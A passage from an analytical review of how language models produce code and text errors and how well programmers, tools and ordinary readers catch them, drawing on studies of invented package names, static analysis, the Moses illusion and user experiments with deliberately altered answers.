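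The statistics also depend on how errors are defined. Voronkova and colleagues tested five open models of around 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, on two standard collections of short Python exercises. They classified each failure by the error that Python raised during testing, and a logical error meant that the function's output failed the test. They report that logical errors account for about 78 percent of incorrect programs, with the share ranging from 62.9 to 90.6 percent depending on the model and the collection.

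The 78 percent probably includes obvious errors as well as subtle ones. One hallucination that Voronkova and colleagues print is a function whose body contains only `pass`, which tells Python to do nothing. It presumably fails its test in the same way as a function with a small arithmetic error, but any programmer can see that it is empty. The tests also caught all of these errors, so they would be silent failures only for a programmer who had no tests or whose tests left out the relevant case.

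Dasu and colleagues, who excluded ordinary bugs, found a different distribution. They tested 17 open-weight models (ones anyone can download and run) on 270 requests that the models should have refused or corrected. Some requests named a package that does not exist, and others asked for something mathematically impossible, such as lossless compression that shrinks every file. The models wrote unsupported code in 54 percent of cases and refused in 31 percent.

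In about 47 percent of the hallucinations, the code would fail early because it tries to install, import or call something that doesn't exist. In another 43 percent, the code would run, and the only error is a false claim about what it does. In 2 percent, the code would fail to parse. Claude Opus 4.6 assigned these labels and agreed with a human on 29 of the 30 cases the researchers checked. The requests were meant to provoke hallucinations, so these percentages don't describe everyday programming.

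### Willison's argument and Krycho's reply

In *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) argued that many programmers worry about the wrong errors. He was responding to people who lost confidence in language models after one invented a method or a whole library. He wrote that running the code exposes these errors immediately, and the programmer can then fix them or give the error message back to the model. Some systems run their own code and correct it without help. Readers of prose have no comparable check and have to find false statements through their own judgement and research.

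Willison thinks the real danger in generated code is a mistake that doesn't stop it from running. Generated code is easy to trust because it tends to have sensible names, convincing comments and a logical structure. He recommends running the code by hand and watching it work, because neither careful review nor a full set of automated tests can prove that it does the right thing. His claim about hallucinations depends on defining them narrowly, as references to things that don't exist. If the wrong average of 16.5 counted as a hallucination, as it does for Voronkova and colleagues, the title of his post would be false.

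Chris Krycho replied a week later in *Yes, Hallucinations are the “Least Dangerous”—Exactly*. He agreed that invented methods are the least dangerous errors but thought programmers were right to lose confidence when they saw one. Whether a method exists is one of the most basic facts about a program, and a tool can check it without running the code. He argued that a model that gets this wrong will certainly get subtler things wrong too.

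The two positions are compatible. Willison ranks errors by the damage they are likely to do, while Krycho treats a visible error as evidence about undiscovered ones. The error shares in *CodeTD* partly support Krycho. Wrong answers were the most common failure for all five models, so a programmer who saw code from one of them crash had good reason to expect wrong answers too.

The number of crashes is a poor guide to the number of wrong answers. On one of the two collections, the figures from Voronkova and colleagues imply that about 19% of Qwen2.5-Coder's programs failed with a crash or similar error, compared with about 15% of CodeLlama's. But only about 33% of Qwen2.5-Coder's programs gave wrong answers, compared with 59% of CodeLlama's, so a programmer who judged the two models by their obvious errors would have picked the worse one.

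Running a program exposes an invented method only if the program calls it, which is also a gap in Willison's argument. Testing the sensor function on a complete set of readings would not reveal an invented method in the code that handles missing ones. His advice to test by hand helps only if the programmer thinks of that case. Experiments with planted bugs give some idea of how often programmers find such errors.

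### Invented package names

The hardest case for Willison's argument is an invented package name. A package is a library that programmers download from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. If a model recommends a package that doesn't exist, the download fails and the programmer sees an error message. But anyone can register an unused name, and after that the download succeeds. If the new package contains malicious code, the programmer installs it without noticing anything wrong.

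An error in text usually stays as easy or as hard to notice as it was when the model wrote it. An invented package name in generated code can become both harder to notice and more serious. While no package with that name exists, the install fails, so the error is obvious and harmless. If someone later registers a malicious package under the name, the install succeeds and can run the attacker's code.

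According to Communications of the ACM's *Nonsense and Malicious Packages*, Joseph Spracklen and colleagues analysed 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code from 16 models to measure how often models invent package names. On average, 5.2 percent of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with 21.7 percent for open-source models. The models tended to repeat the same invented names, so an attacker could predict some of them.

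*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) updates these figures with 199,840 code samples from five recent models. Between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of package mentions referred to packages that do not exist, about the same rate as commercial models in 2024. The gap between open and commercial models had disappeared.

All five models invented the same 104 names. An earlier version of the paper reported 127, but 26 of those were correct import statements in which the module's name differs from that of the package containing it. Even a mechanical check against a list of packages can therefore raise false alarms.

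People registered about 1 percent of the invented names within six months. The researchers had accidentally left their list of names public during that time, but the names on it were no more likely to be registered than unpublished ones. At least 23 of the names that the models suggested had previously hosted malware, which the registries had removed. After the experiment, someone registered malware under one of the invented names.

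These results suggest that most invented package names are the minor obstacle Willison describes. A few could do serious harm, and a programmer can't tell which ones from the generated code. Checking that a package exists is not enough, because someone may have published a malicious package under the invented name. Spracklen recommends using lists of packages that people have vetted.

A name can also match a real package by accident. Dasu and colleagues describe a model that recommended `pywfm` for reading oscilloscope files. The real `pywfm` is an unrelated machine learning tool from 2015.

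Invented details can make a false name more convincing. MiniMax-M3 had the lowest hallucination rate of the 17 models that Dasu and colleagues tested, but when asked about a nonexistent package for cleaning up text that users submit to a website, it described the package as a Microsoft library. The researchers point out that this false attribution takes away the reader's reason to check the registry. Across all 17 models, the rate of invention was 94 percent for npm packages and 63 percent for PyPI packages. These rates are much higher than the 3.6 to 5.0 percent above because the prompts named a nonexistent package and told the model to use it. They measure how often models go along with a false premise, so the two sets of rates aren't comparable.

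### What static analysis can catch

Static analysis tools examine code without running it. They can compare each call with a description of the library, so they might find an invented method in a line that rarely runs. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these tools catch in Python programs that six models wrote for three sets of tasks involving libraries. Between 8.1 and 40 percent of the responses used library features that do not exist. The paper's definition of a library hallucination is fairly broad and includes giving a real function the wrong type of data.

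The tools detected between 14 and 85 percent of the library hallucinations and between 16 and 70 percent of all errors, depending on the model and the tasks. Miranda-Pena and colleagues inspected 200 library hallucinations from each set by hand and found that the tools had often flagged a faulty program for the wrong reason. They also judged how many of the hallucinations static analysis could plausibly catch. The table gives their combined results for Mypy and Pyright, two widely used tools.

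| Set of tasks | Flagged | Flagged for the right reason | Could plausibly be caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 56.7% | 37.6% | 77.0% |
| ODEX | 19.0% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| BigCodeBench | 23.0% | 10.0% | 48.5% |

The limits come partly from Python, where a value's type can depend on the data. For example, averaging one column of a table gives a different type of object than averaging two, and later code may work with only one of those types. More than a third of the apparent hallucinations in ODEX and BigCodeBench had little to do with the model. They came from tasks that didn't clearly specify what the code should receive or return.

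The tools also raise false alarms. On BigCodeBench, about two in three of the programs Pyright flagged had no error, and it flagged only 20 percent of GPT-4's faulty programs.

Static analysis is even less help with faulty logic. Voronkova and colleagues tested how well Pylint, another common tool, separates correct programs from incorrect ones. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, it scored between 51 and 64. The line that counts a missing reading as zero is valid Python, so a tool with no information about the function's purpose has no basis for flagging it.

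Miranda-Pena and colleagues also asked OpenAI's o3-mini to repair the programs that had failed, which is close to Willison's suggestion of giving the error back to a model. On DS-1000, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran rose from 76.8 to 85.3 percent, but the share that passed their tests rose only from 47.7 to 49.3 percent. The share that ran but gave a wrong result therefore grew from 29.1 to 36.0 percent. For Gemma2 2B, a much smaller model, it grew from 41.3 to 68.2 percent.

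Roughly four in five of the GPT-4 programs that ran only after the repair still failed their tests. A programmer without those tests would have seen the error message disappear and had no sign that the program was still wrong. Most of the models in the study are several generations old, and a current model might do better, but the absence of an error message still wouldn't show that the result is right.

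## Psychological research on why readers overlook errors

When no test or error message exposes a mistake, someone has to notice it by reading. Psychologists studied how people fail at this long before language models existed. They planted errors in questions, statements and stories, and participants often missed them even when they knew the correct facts. These experiments used text written by people, so they can suggest which of a model's errors readers will miss, but not how many.

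### Wrong words that nearly fit

The best-known example is the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" People usually answer "two", although in the Bible Noah took the animals. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion, and Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated it in 1981. Although they warned participants that some questions might be faulty, participants who knew the facts still gave the expected answer to 52.3 percent of the faulty questions (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020, *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*). That figure is based on only four questions, according to a table of two decades of such experiments in *Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002). When Erickson and Mattson turned the questions into statements for people to mark true or false, the rate fell to 26.5 percent.

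A wrong word has to resemble the right one for readers to miss it. The Moses illusion disappears if the question names Nixon instead of Moses. In a Dutch experiment listed in Büttner's table, people missed 29 percent of closely related substitutes and 16 percent of less related ones.

Readers can also miss a wrong name because it resembles the right one. Shafto and MacKay (2000), in *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions*, asked people about the famous line that Louis Armstrong spoke when he first set foot on the moon. People usually accepted such questions, although they knew that Louis Armstrong was a jazz musician. By Büttner's figures, people responded correctly to 70 percent of questions when the substitute was related to the correct term only in meaning, but to 51 percent when it was also related in sound. Büttner doubts that sound explains the Armstrong case, because the surname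 alone perfectly matches Neil Armstrong's.

*Partial matching in the Moses illusion* (Kamas, Reder and Ayers, 1996) summarises four explanations of the illusion that Reder and Kusbit (1991) tested. One was that people notice the error but, out of politeness, answer the question they think the experimenter meant. If so, ignoring errors on purpose should be harder than reporting them. But participants told to ignore errors and answer the gist of the question were faster and made fewer mistakes than those told to report errors.

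Skipping over the wrong word doesn't seem to explain why people miss the error. When participants read the questions one word at a time, they spent slightly longer on the wrong word if they missed the error than if they caught it. Failure to recall the right name doesn't seem to explain much either. Reder and Kusbit had some participants study the relevant facts beforehand, which made their answers faster and more accurate but hardly improved detection. By Büttner's figures, participants missed 31 percent of the errors after studying and 35 percent without studying.

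The remaining explanation was partial matching, in which readers compare a sentence with what they remember and accept it if enough of it fits. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures who received commands from God that involved water, so Moses fits well enough. This habit is usually sensible, because people rarely phrase a question exactly as someone else remembers the answer. But it would let through many plausible hallucinations, such as the transposed torque in the pump checklist, which has the right bolts, unit and digits.

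Speckmann and Unkelbach tested the politeness explanation again by giving 98 students 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them faulty, that always included "can't say" as an option. On average, the students still gave the Moses-type answer to 9.7 of the 20 faulty questions and chose "can't say" for only 7.9.

### Better detection or more suspicion

A reader can catch more errors by telling true from false more accurately, or simply by objecting more often. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing decisions made under uncertainty, separates these two possibilities. It defines sensitivity, written d′, as

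d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the detection rate. The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 77 percent becomes about 0.75. A sensitivity of 0 means the reader can't tell false statements from true ones at all.

The criterion is a separate quantity that describes how much evidence a reader needs before calling a statement wrong:

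c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

A high criterion means that he seldom objects. Suppose he reads 1,000 statements, 100 of them false, and then reads a similar set after a general warning that the text may contain errors:

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| False statements he marks as wrong | 50 of 100 | 77 of 100 |
| True statements he marks as wrong | 60 of 900 | 204 of 900 |
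| Sensitivity | 0 − (−1.5) = 1.5 | 0.75 − (−0.75) = 1.5 |
| Criterion | 0.75 | 0 |

After the warning, the reader catches 27 more errors but raises 144 more false alarms. He is more suspicious but no better at telling true statements from false ones. His sensitivity, which measures that ability, would have risen to about 2.2 if he had caught 77 errors and still raised only 60 false alarms.

Kamas and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to the Moses illusion, using slightly different formulas. In one experiment, some students answered questions and said "can't say" to the faulty ones. Others only pressed a button to say whether each question was faulty. The second group caught 62 percent of the faulty questions, compared with 40 percent in the first, but also rejected 11 percent of the sound ones, compared with 5 percent. The difference in sensitivity was not statistically significant.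 The formulas above, applied to the group averages, give a sensitivity of about 1.4 for the first group and 1.5 for the second, while the criterion falls from 0.95 to 0.46.

The comparison is imperfect because the first group could also answer "don't know", and did so for 19 percent of the faulty questions, while the second group had to choose one of two buttons. The two groups treated almost the same share of faulty questions as sound, at 37 and 38 percent. The detection rates alone would therefore make searching for errors look much more effective than it was.

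Drawing attention to the critical word helped people notice errors. In two further experiments, Kamas and colleagues printed that word in capitals (MOSES, for example), whether it was right or wrong. The share of errors that people missed fell from 34 to 25 percent on average, and sensitivity rose, though people also became more ready to object.

Kamas and colleagues concluded that readers match features of a word, such as "biblical" and "leader", as well as whole words. They therefore tried first asking a question that highlighted a difference between Moses and Noah, such as which sea Moses parted. According to Büttner's table, people then caught 59 percent of the errors, compared with 47 percent after an unrelated question. This suggests that prompting readers to think about how a term differs from similar terms could be more useful than a general warning.

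### Knowledge, money and time

Readers who know a subject well catch more errors in it, but they still miss some. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, gave graduate students in biology and history questions from both fields. One question was about the American state where the forty-niners were searching for oil, though they were actually searching for gold. The students missed fewer errors in their own subject but did not catch them all, even when the errors were in bold and underlined.

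Ignorance of the facts explains little of the illusion. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) report in *Moses illusions, fast and slow* that the illusion rate in Speckmann and Unkelbach's second experiment was 54 percent over all the faulty questions and 52 percent without those on which participants failed a knowledge test. Lack of effort also seems to explain little, because paying participants for correct answers reduced the illusion only slightly.

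Extra time has a larger effect. Beucler and colleagues asked 100 people 20 questions, half of them faulty. Participants first had five seconds to answer while remembering a pattern of crosses, and then answered again with no time limit. Their accuracy on the faulty questions rose from 20.4 to 35.9 percent, while their accuracy on the sound ones stayed at about 90 percent. In 63 percent of cases, they were wrong about the faulty question both times.

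Even under time pressure, people who fell for the illusion were less confident in those answers than in their answers to questions without errors. They seem to have partly registered the error without acting on it. A study that only asks readers to mark statements as right or wrong would miss this, so it may be worth also asking how confident they are.

### Easy reading and repetition

Text that is easy to read may get less scrutiny. Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, printed the Moses question in either a clear black font or a harder-to-read grey script. With the clear font, 88 percent of students answered "two", compared with 53 percent with the script. But the script also reduced the share who correctly answered "Switzerland", from 88 to 53 percent, on a question with no error, which asked which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate,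 banks and pocket knives.

These differences are large, but only 32 students took part, and each group answered just one faulty question and one sound one. A second experiment with 60 students used a question about Joshua being swallowed, which should have named Jonah. The share who answered "whale" or "fish" fell from 47 to 23 percent with the harder-to-read font, while the other differences were too small to rule out chance. Another reason for caution is that a well-known finding that students made fewer mistakes on a reasoning test in a barely legible font later failed to replicate.

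Song and Schwarz suggest that people take ease of reading as a sign of familiarity and then trust the first answer that comes to mind. They cite other experiments in which people more readily accepted statements printed in easily legible colours, or sayings that rhymed. If they are right, fluent wording could have the same effect as a clear font, and language models write fluently whether or not they are correct. But the font experiments did not vary the wording, so they did not test this.

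Repetition also makes a statement easier to process. People tend to rate repeated statements as truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) found that repetition made false statements, such as "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth", seem truer even to participants who knew better. Many psychologists had assumed that the effect applied only to claims people couldn't judge from their own knowledge. Fazio, Brashier and colleagues measured knowledge using general estimates of how many people know each fact and a test of what each participant knew. They used the term knowledge neglect for cases where people have the relevant knowledge but don't use it.

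They also fitted statistical models to the answers to test whether people consult their knowledge first or go by how easily a statement reads. *Rethinking Knowledge’s Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) describes the model they proposed as giving priority to ease of reading. This supports the claim that people sometimes neglect what they know, but not that they always do. A higher truth rating in a laboratory also doesn't prove that someone believes the statement or would act on it.

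Some errors in stories stayed with people after they finished reading. Fazio, Barber and colleagues, in *Creating illusions of knowledge*, tested people's general knowledge two weeks before giving them stories with errors such as "Franklin invented the light bulb". One of the researchers wrote in The Conversation that people were as likely to pick up false information when it contradicted what they knew as when it didn't. The article also describes readers who checked stories sentence by sentence and caught about 30 percent of the errors, although they knew enough to catch at least 70 percent.

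### The type of error

Readers can also miss logical absurdities. Barton and Sanford (1993) asked people where to bury the survivors of an accident, a question whose problem can be spotted without specialist knowledge. In one of their experiments, listed in Büttner's table, 60 percent of participants noticed the problem when the question mentioned "survivors", but only 17.5 percent did when it used a word such as "injured". Injured people are alive too, but the word states this less directly.

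The type of accident also affected detection in another experiment. When the accident was a plane crash, 26 to 46 percent noticed the problem, compared with 73 to 93 percent when it was a bicycle crash. Burials fit the usual idea of a plane crash, so the question seems reasonable until someone thinks about the word "survivors". Detection varied so widely within this one type of error that the label "logical error" would be a poor guide to how many people notice it.

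An error's position in the sentence can also affect detection. Baker and Wagner (1987) had people underline false information in short paragraphs. Büttner reports that participants caught 80 percent of the errors in main clauses and 69 percent of those in subordinate clauses. Brédart and Modolo (1988) found a larger effect in French. People missed 9.2 percent of errors when the sentence focused on the wrong name, as in "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind", but 34.1 percent when it focused on another word. Kamas and colleagues point out that this experiment had no matching correct sentences, so the emphasis may only have made people more suspicious.

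None of these comparisons covers slips and omissions, which matter in proofreading, spreadsheets and problem solving. If someone types "rennt" instead of "rent" in a spreadsheet of a family's yearly expenses, a reader can see the slip on the page. If a formula multiplies the monthly rent by 4 instead of 12, the reader has to know how the total should be calculated. If the sheet leaves out car insurance, readers have to think of it themselves, because every entry they read may be correct.

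Partial matching suggests that the misspelling should be easiest to notice and the missing insurance hardest, because what is on the page fits what the reader knows. The Moses experiments can't confirm this order because they tested wrong words, not missing ones. The order could also vary. A tenant who pays 1,000 a month would find a total of 4,000 for a year's rent absurd, while a misspelling in a long column might go unnoticed.

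### Rare errors

In the experiments by Kamas and colleagues, Speckmann and Unkelbach, and Beucler and colleagues, half the test questions were faulty. Errors in real text can be far rarer: doctors found hallucinations in only 1.47 percent of sentences in the clinical notes that Asgari and colleagues examined. In *Memory and the Moses illusion*, Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010) varied how common the faulty questions were and found that people were better at catching them when they were more common. If this also holds at very low rates, laboratory experiments overstate how many errors an ordinary reader would catch.

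Signal detection theory offers one explanation. Suppose the reader from the earlier example has not yet been warned and reads 1,000 statements, of which only 10 are false. With the same sensitivity and criterion, he catches 5 errors and raises 66 false alarms. He makes about 13 unnecessary checks for every error he catches, compared with just over one when 100 statements were false. He could reasonably raise his criterion and object less often, which would lower his detection rate without changing his ability to tell true statements from false ones.

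He might also start reading less carefully, which would lower his sensitivity. Experimenters can tell the two explanations apart by the false alarms. A higher criterion reduces both detection and false alarms, while careless reading reduces detection without a matching fall in false alarms. The result from Bottoms and colleagues is compatible with either.

Researchers who study visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage, have described a similar pattern called the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a target more often when targets are rare. How far this applies to reading is debatable. Luggage screeners know roughly what a weapon looks like and study the image only to find one, whereas readers usually want to learn something from the text, and a false sentence may look no different from a true one. The experiment by Bottoms and colleagues is closer to reading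 than any search for an object, but answering trivia questions is still very different from reading a ten-page report.

### Predictions for model output

These findings lead to several predictions about text from language models. The predictions don't depend on how harmful an error would be, so a test of them should compare equally serious errors.

| Change | Predicted result | Result that would count against it |
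|---|---|---|
| Replace a correct term with a close relative instead of a distant one | Readers who know the correct term catch fewer of the close substitutes | They catch both equally often |
| Warn readers that the text may contain errors | Detection and false alarms both rise, but sensitivity does not | Detection rises without more false alarms |
| Rewrite clumsy text to read smoothly, keeping the same claims | Readers catch fewer errors and doubt fewer correct statements | Neither number falls |
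| Repeat a false claim several times in an answer | Even readers who know better rate it as truer | Only readers who lack the knowledge rate it as truer |
| Spread the same errors through much more correct text | Readers catch a smaller share of them | The share stays the same |
| Give the text to experts | They catch more errors than other readers but miss some that they can correct in a separate quiz | They catch every error they can correct |

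Experimenters testing these predictions would need to include correct statements, to count false alarms, and find out what each reader knew beforehand. Bottoms and colleagues found that people who missed an error were more likely to repeat it in a later quiz, so a knowledge test given after the experiment can underestimate what readers knew before it. Fazio, Barber and colleagues avoided this problem by testing readers two weeks before the experiment.

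The prediction about omissions has the least evidence. To test it, experimenters could delete a warning from some copies of a set of safety instructions and change one word of that warning in others, making both versions equally dangerous to follow. If partial matching extends to missing information, readers who know the correct warning should overlook its absence more often than the wrong word. If they noticed the missing warning at least as often as the wrong word, that would count against the idea.

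## Experiments with ordinary readers of altered answers

Only a few experiments have tested how ordinary readers judge false text from language models. In the main ones, researchers told a model to write errors or pushed it to guess. Readers missed subtle errors much more often than obvious ones, but the detection rates depended heavily on how the researchers produced the errors and counted the responses.

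### Minor and major alterations

In January 2024, Nahar and colleagues showed 419 adults in the United States answers written by GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old. They took the questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and left out contentious and obscure subjects. GPT-3.5 first wrote a correct answer of two or three sentences, which the researchers checked by hand.

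The researchers then told the model it was playing a game that it would win by proving it could produce hallucinated content. For a minor alteration, they asked for "subtle fabrications", such as changed details, that kept the answer believable. For a major one, they asked for "substantial and noticeable" fabrications that were still believable if possible. For a question about Napoleon's height, the correct answer gave it as 5 feet 6.5 inches, slightly below average for men of his time. The minor alteration changed this to 5 feet 4 inches, and the major one changed it to 7 feet 2 inches.

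To confirm that the altered answers were false, Nahar and colleagues kept only questions for which two models agreed that neither altered answer implied the correct one. This is a weak test, because an answer can be true without implying the correct one. If some of the slightly altered answers were true, readers were right to accept them.

Each participant saw 18 answers, six of each kind, and never saw two versions of the same answer. They rated accuracy from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate), with 3 meaning unsure. The researchers counted a rating of 1 or 2 as correct for an altered answer, and 4 or 5 as correct for a genuine one. The table combines results from participants who saw a warning and those who did not. Its percentages of genuine answers rated inaccurate and altered answers rated accurate are 100 minus the published figures.

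| Answer | Rated inaccurate | Unsure | Rated accurate | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 8.31% | 19.41% | 72.28% | 3.99 |
| Minor alteration | 28.56% | 23.55% | 47.89% | 3.21 |
| Major alteration | 52.94% | 22.08% | 24.98% | 2.43 |

### Chance and "unsure"

Nahar and colleagues describe detection as near or below chance, which they put at 40 percent because two of the five ratings count as correct. That benchmark fits readers who pick ratings at random, but readers who can't tell true answers from false ones may still prefer some ratings to others. They would rate false answers inaccurate just as often as genuine ones, which in this experiment was about 8 percent of the time.

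By that standard, catching 28.56 percent of the minor alterations is poor but clearly better than guessing. The figure is low partly because participants were reluctant to call anything inaccurate. They rated only about 30 percent of all answers as inaccurate, although two thirds were false.

Counting "unsure" as a miss also lowers the detection rate. This is reasonable because an unsure reader hasn't marked the answer as wrong, but that reader may look it up before acting on it. Participants detected 28.56 percent of the minor alterations and rated about 48 percent as accurate, so they didn't believe all the alterations counted as missed.

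If "unsure" counted as noticing an error, the detection rates would rise to 52 percent for minor alterations and 75 percent for major ones, while the share of genuine answers that readers doubted would rise from 8 to 28 percent. The gap between the two detection rates would fall only from 24 to 23 percentage points. The finding that readers miss more minor alterations than major ones is therefore more reliable than either detection rate.

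### Warnings

For about half the participants, every answer came with a notice, modelled on ChatGPT's, that the responses might contain inaccurate information. These participants detected 31.76 percent of minor alterations and 57.39 percent of major ones, compared with 25.28 percent and 48.39 percent among those who saw no notice. They were no more likely to rate genuine answers inaccurate, doing so 8.0 percent of the time, compared with 8.6 percent without the notice.

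With a warning, readers' sensitivity, calculated from the overall percentages, rose from about 0.7 to 0.9 for minor alterations and from 1.3 to 1.6 for major ones. This counts against the prediction, drawn from research on the Moses illusion, that a warning makes readers more suspicious but no better at telling true from false.

However, the improvement was small. The average rating on the five-point scale fell by 0.16 for minor alterations and 0.26 for major ones. For major alterations, detection rose by 9 percentage points while the share of "unsure" ratings fell by 4.4, so part of the gain may have come from the notice encouraging unsure readers to decide. According to the paper's ethics statement, the researchers told participants that the texts could include hallucinations. If they also told the group without the notice, the experiment compared repeated reminders with a single warning.

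The notice led people to dislike more of the altered answers, but it didn't measurably change how often they liked or shared them. They shared 12 percent of the answers with minor alterations and 15 percent of the genuine answers.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how much medical students followed its diagnostic advice. Blanchard and colleagues think it is more promising to tell people where a system tends to fail, but few studies have tried this.

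### Search results

Search results might give readers information about the answer in front of them, which a warning does not. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this with 560 people and answers from GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. This time, the researchers also checked the altered answers by hand. Each participant rated nine answers, three of each kind.

One group saw only the questions and answers. Another also saw screenshots of the top three Google results for each question. People in the third group were given a search bar with a query already typed in, ran the search and uploaded a screenshot of what they found. The table shows the average accuracy ratings.

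| Group | Genuine | Minor alteration | Major alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Supplied results | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Supplied search results and readers' own searches lowered the ratings of altered answers by similar amounts, but only readers' own searches raised the ratings of genuine answers. The gap in ratings between genuine answers and those with minor alterations was 0.32 points without search results, 0.62 with supplied results and 0.74 with readers' own searches. Search results therefore helped readers tell the two apart and didn't just make them more suspicious.

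Even so, the average rating of minor alterations stayed on the "accurate" side of the scale, although about nine in ten sets of search results contained a correct answer to the question. This may be because a page can answer the question without mentioning the altered detail. Someone who looks up what happens if you swallow gum will probably learn that it is usually harmless, but may find nothing about an invented figure for how long it takes to pass through the body.

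The third group did less independent checking than "own search" suggests. They left 97 percent of the queries unchanged, and 64 percent of their results duplicated the supplied ones. Only 1,072 of their 1,593 screenshots were usable, and the main analysis included people who failed to upload a proper one. Some may not have searched at all, so the effect of a careful search could be larger. The paper reports average ratings but no detection rates, so its results can't be compared directly with the 28.56 percent in the first experiment.

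Participants were less confident in their ratings of minor alterations than of major ones, even though they rated the minor ones as more accurate. People who fell for the Moses illusion were also less confident in those answers, so readers may accept an error despite having doubts about it.

The researchers also used a short questionnaire to measure how much each person enjoyed analytical thinking. Those who enjoyed it more were more confident in their ratings overall. But they gave lower ratings only to answers with major alterations, not minor ones, so enjoying analytical thinking doesn't seem to be enough to detect subtle errors.

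### One wrong word in fifteen seconds

Nahar and colleagues decided in advance which alterations should be hard to notice, while Pang and colleagues used readers' performance to determine this. Pang and colleagues had a model describe pictures in exhaustive detail, telling it to make "bold inferences" about anything unclear and never to answer that it didn't know. From these descriptions they built short statements, some correct and some with exactly one wrong word.

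Forty volunteers, all native Chinese speakers, made 4,470 judgments, with five people judging each statement. An error counted as obvious if at least four of the five found it in the 15 seconds allowed, and as elusive if at most two found it, or if three found it slowly. The remaining errors counted as neutral.

The final dataset has 1,259 statements, of which 351 are obvious errors, 219 are elusive errors and 689 are correct. At five judgments per statement, the volunteers' 4,470 judgments would cover only 894 statements, so they presumably never saw some of the dataset.

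The examples of the cloudless sky and the wooden boat also have only five judgments each. All five people caught the first error, and one caught the second. The 95 percent confidence interval for the detection rate is about 48 to 100 percent for the first error and below 1 to about 72 percent for the second. The examples therefore illustrate the difference clearly but give only a rough estimate of its size.

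The labels have the same problem. Suppose each reader independently has a probability p of finding an error. The probability that exactly k of five readers find it is

P(k) = [5! ÷ (k! × (5 − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁵⁻ᵏ

For an error that 60 percent of all readers would find, p is 0.6:

- Five readers find it: 0.6⁵ = 0.078
- Four find it: 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 = 0.259
- Three find it: 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 0.346
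- Two or fewer find it: 0.230 + 0.077 + 0.010 = 0.317

The probability of the label "obvious" is 0.078 + 0.259, or about 34 percent. The probability of "elusive" is at least 32 percent, and higher if responses are slow in some of the cases where three people find the error. The next table shows the same calculation for other errors.

| Share of all readers who would find the error | Labelled obvious | Labelled elusive, at least | Exactly three find it |
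|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 94% | 5% |
| 40% | 9% | 68% | 23% |
| 60% | 34% | 32% | 35% |
| 80% | 74% | 6% | 20% |

The labels work well for errors that nearly everyone or hardly anyone would find, but badly for those in between. If 60 percent of readers would find an error, it would have only about a 5 percent chance of being labelled obvious and a 6 percent chance of being labelled elusive, assuming 20 judges, the same proportional cut-offs and no use of response times.

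### Two directions inside a model

Pang and colleagues then tested whether obvious and elusive errors correspond to different patterns inside a model. As a model processes a picture and a statement, it represents them as long lists of numbers called activations. They averaged the activations for obvious errors and subtracted the average for correct statements. The result is a direction, a pattern of numbers that separates the two groups. They calculated one for elusive errors in the same way.

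They then weakened each direction in turn while the model was running:

x′ = x − α × r × (r · x)

Here x is the original activation, r is the direction scaled to length 1, and r · x measures how strongly x points along r. When α is 1, the formula completely removes the component of x along r. The main tests used α values between 0.7 and 0.9.

Three open models, all small by current standards, answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" when asked whether a statement matched its picture. The paper's "hallucination rate" is the probability of the wrong answer, so it measures how well the model judges statements rather than how often it writes false ones. The table shows by how many percentage points the rate fell.

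| Model | Obvious errors, obvious direction weakened | Obvious errors, elusive direction weakened | Elusive errors, obvious direction weakened | Elusive errors, elusive direction weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 32.1 | 19.6 | 25.0 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.1 | 17.4 | 4.8 | 15.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 35.3 | 17.5 | 26.6 | 19.4 |

At these settings, the same intervention did better on both kinds of error within each model, which contradicts Pang and colleagues' conclusion that each intervention works best on the errors it targets. Only the size of the advantage depended on the kind of error. In LLaVA, for instance, weakening the obvious direction had an advantage of 17.7 points on obvious errors but only 7.2 on elusive ones.

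Tests of the two interventions at many strengths provide better support. At strengths where both worked equally well on obvious errors, weakening the elusive direction worked better on elusive ones. But the test sets were small, roughly 88 obvious and 55 elusive errors, and chance affected the labels.

A drop in wrong answers didn't always bring an equal rise in correct ones. In the smallest model, weakening the obvious direction cut wrong answers on obvious errors by 32 points, but correct answers rose by only 6, while "uncertain" answers rose by 26. Weakening the elusive direction made the two larger models slightly worse at judging correct statements, with wrong answers rising by about 3 and 4 points. The results suggest that models process the two kinds of error somewhat differently, but don't yet show that developers can remove the subtle errors separately.

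### How the designs affect the results

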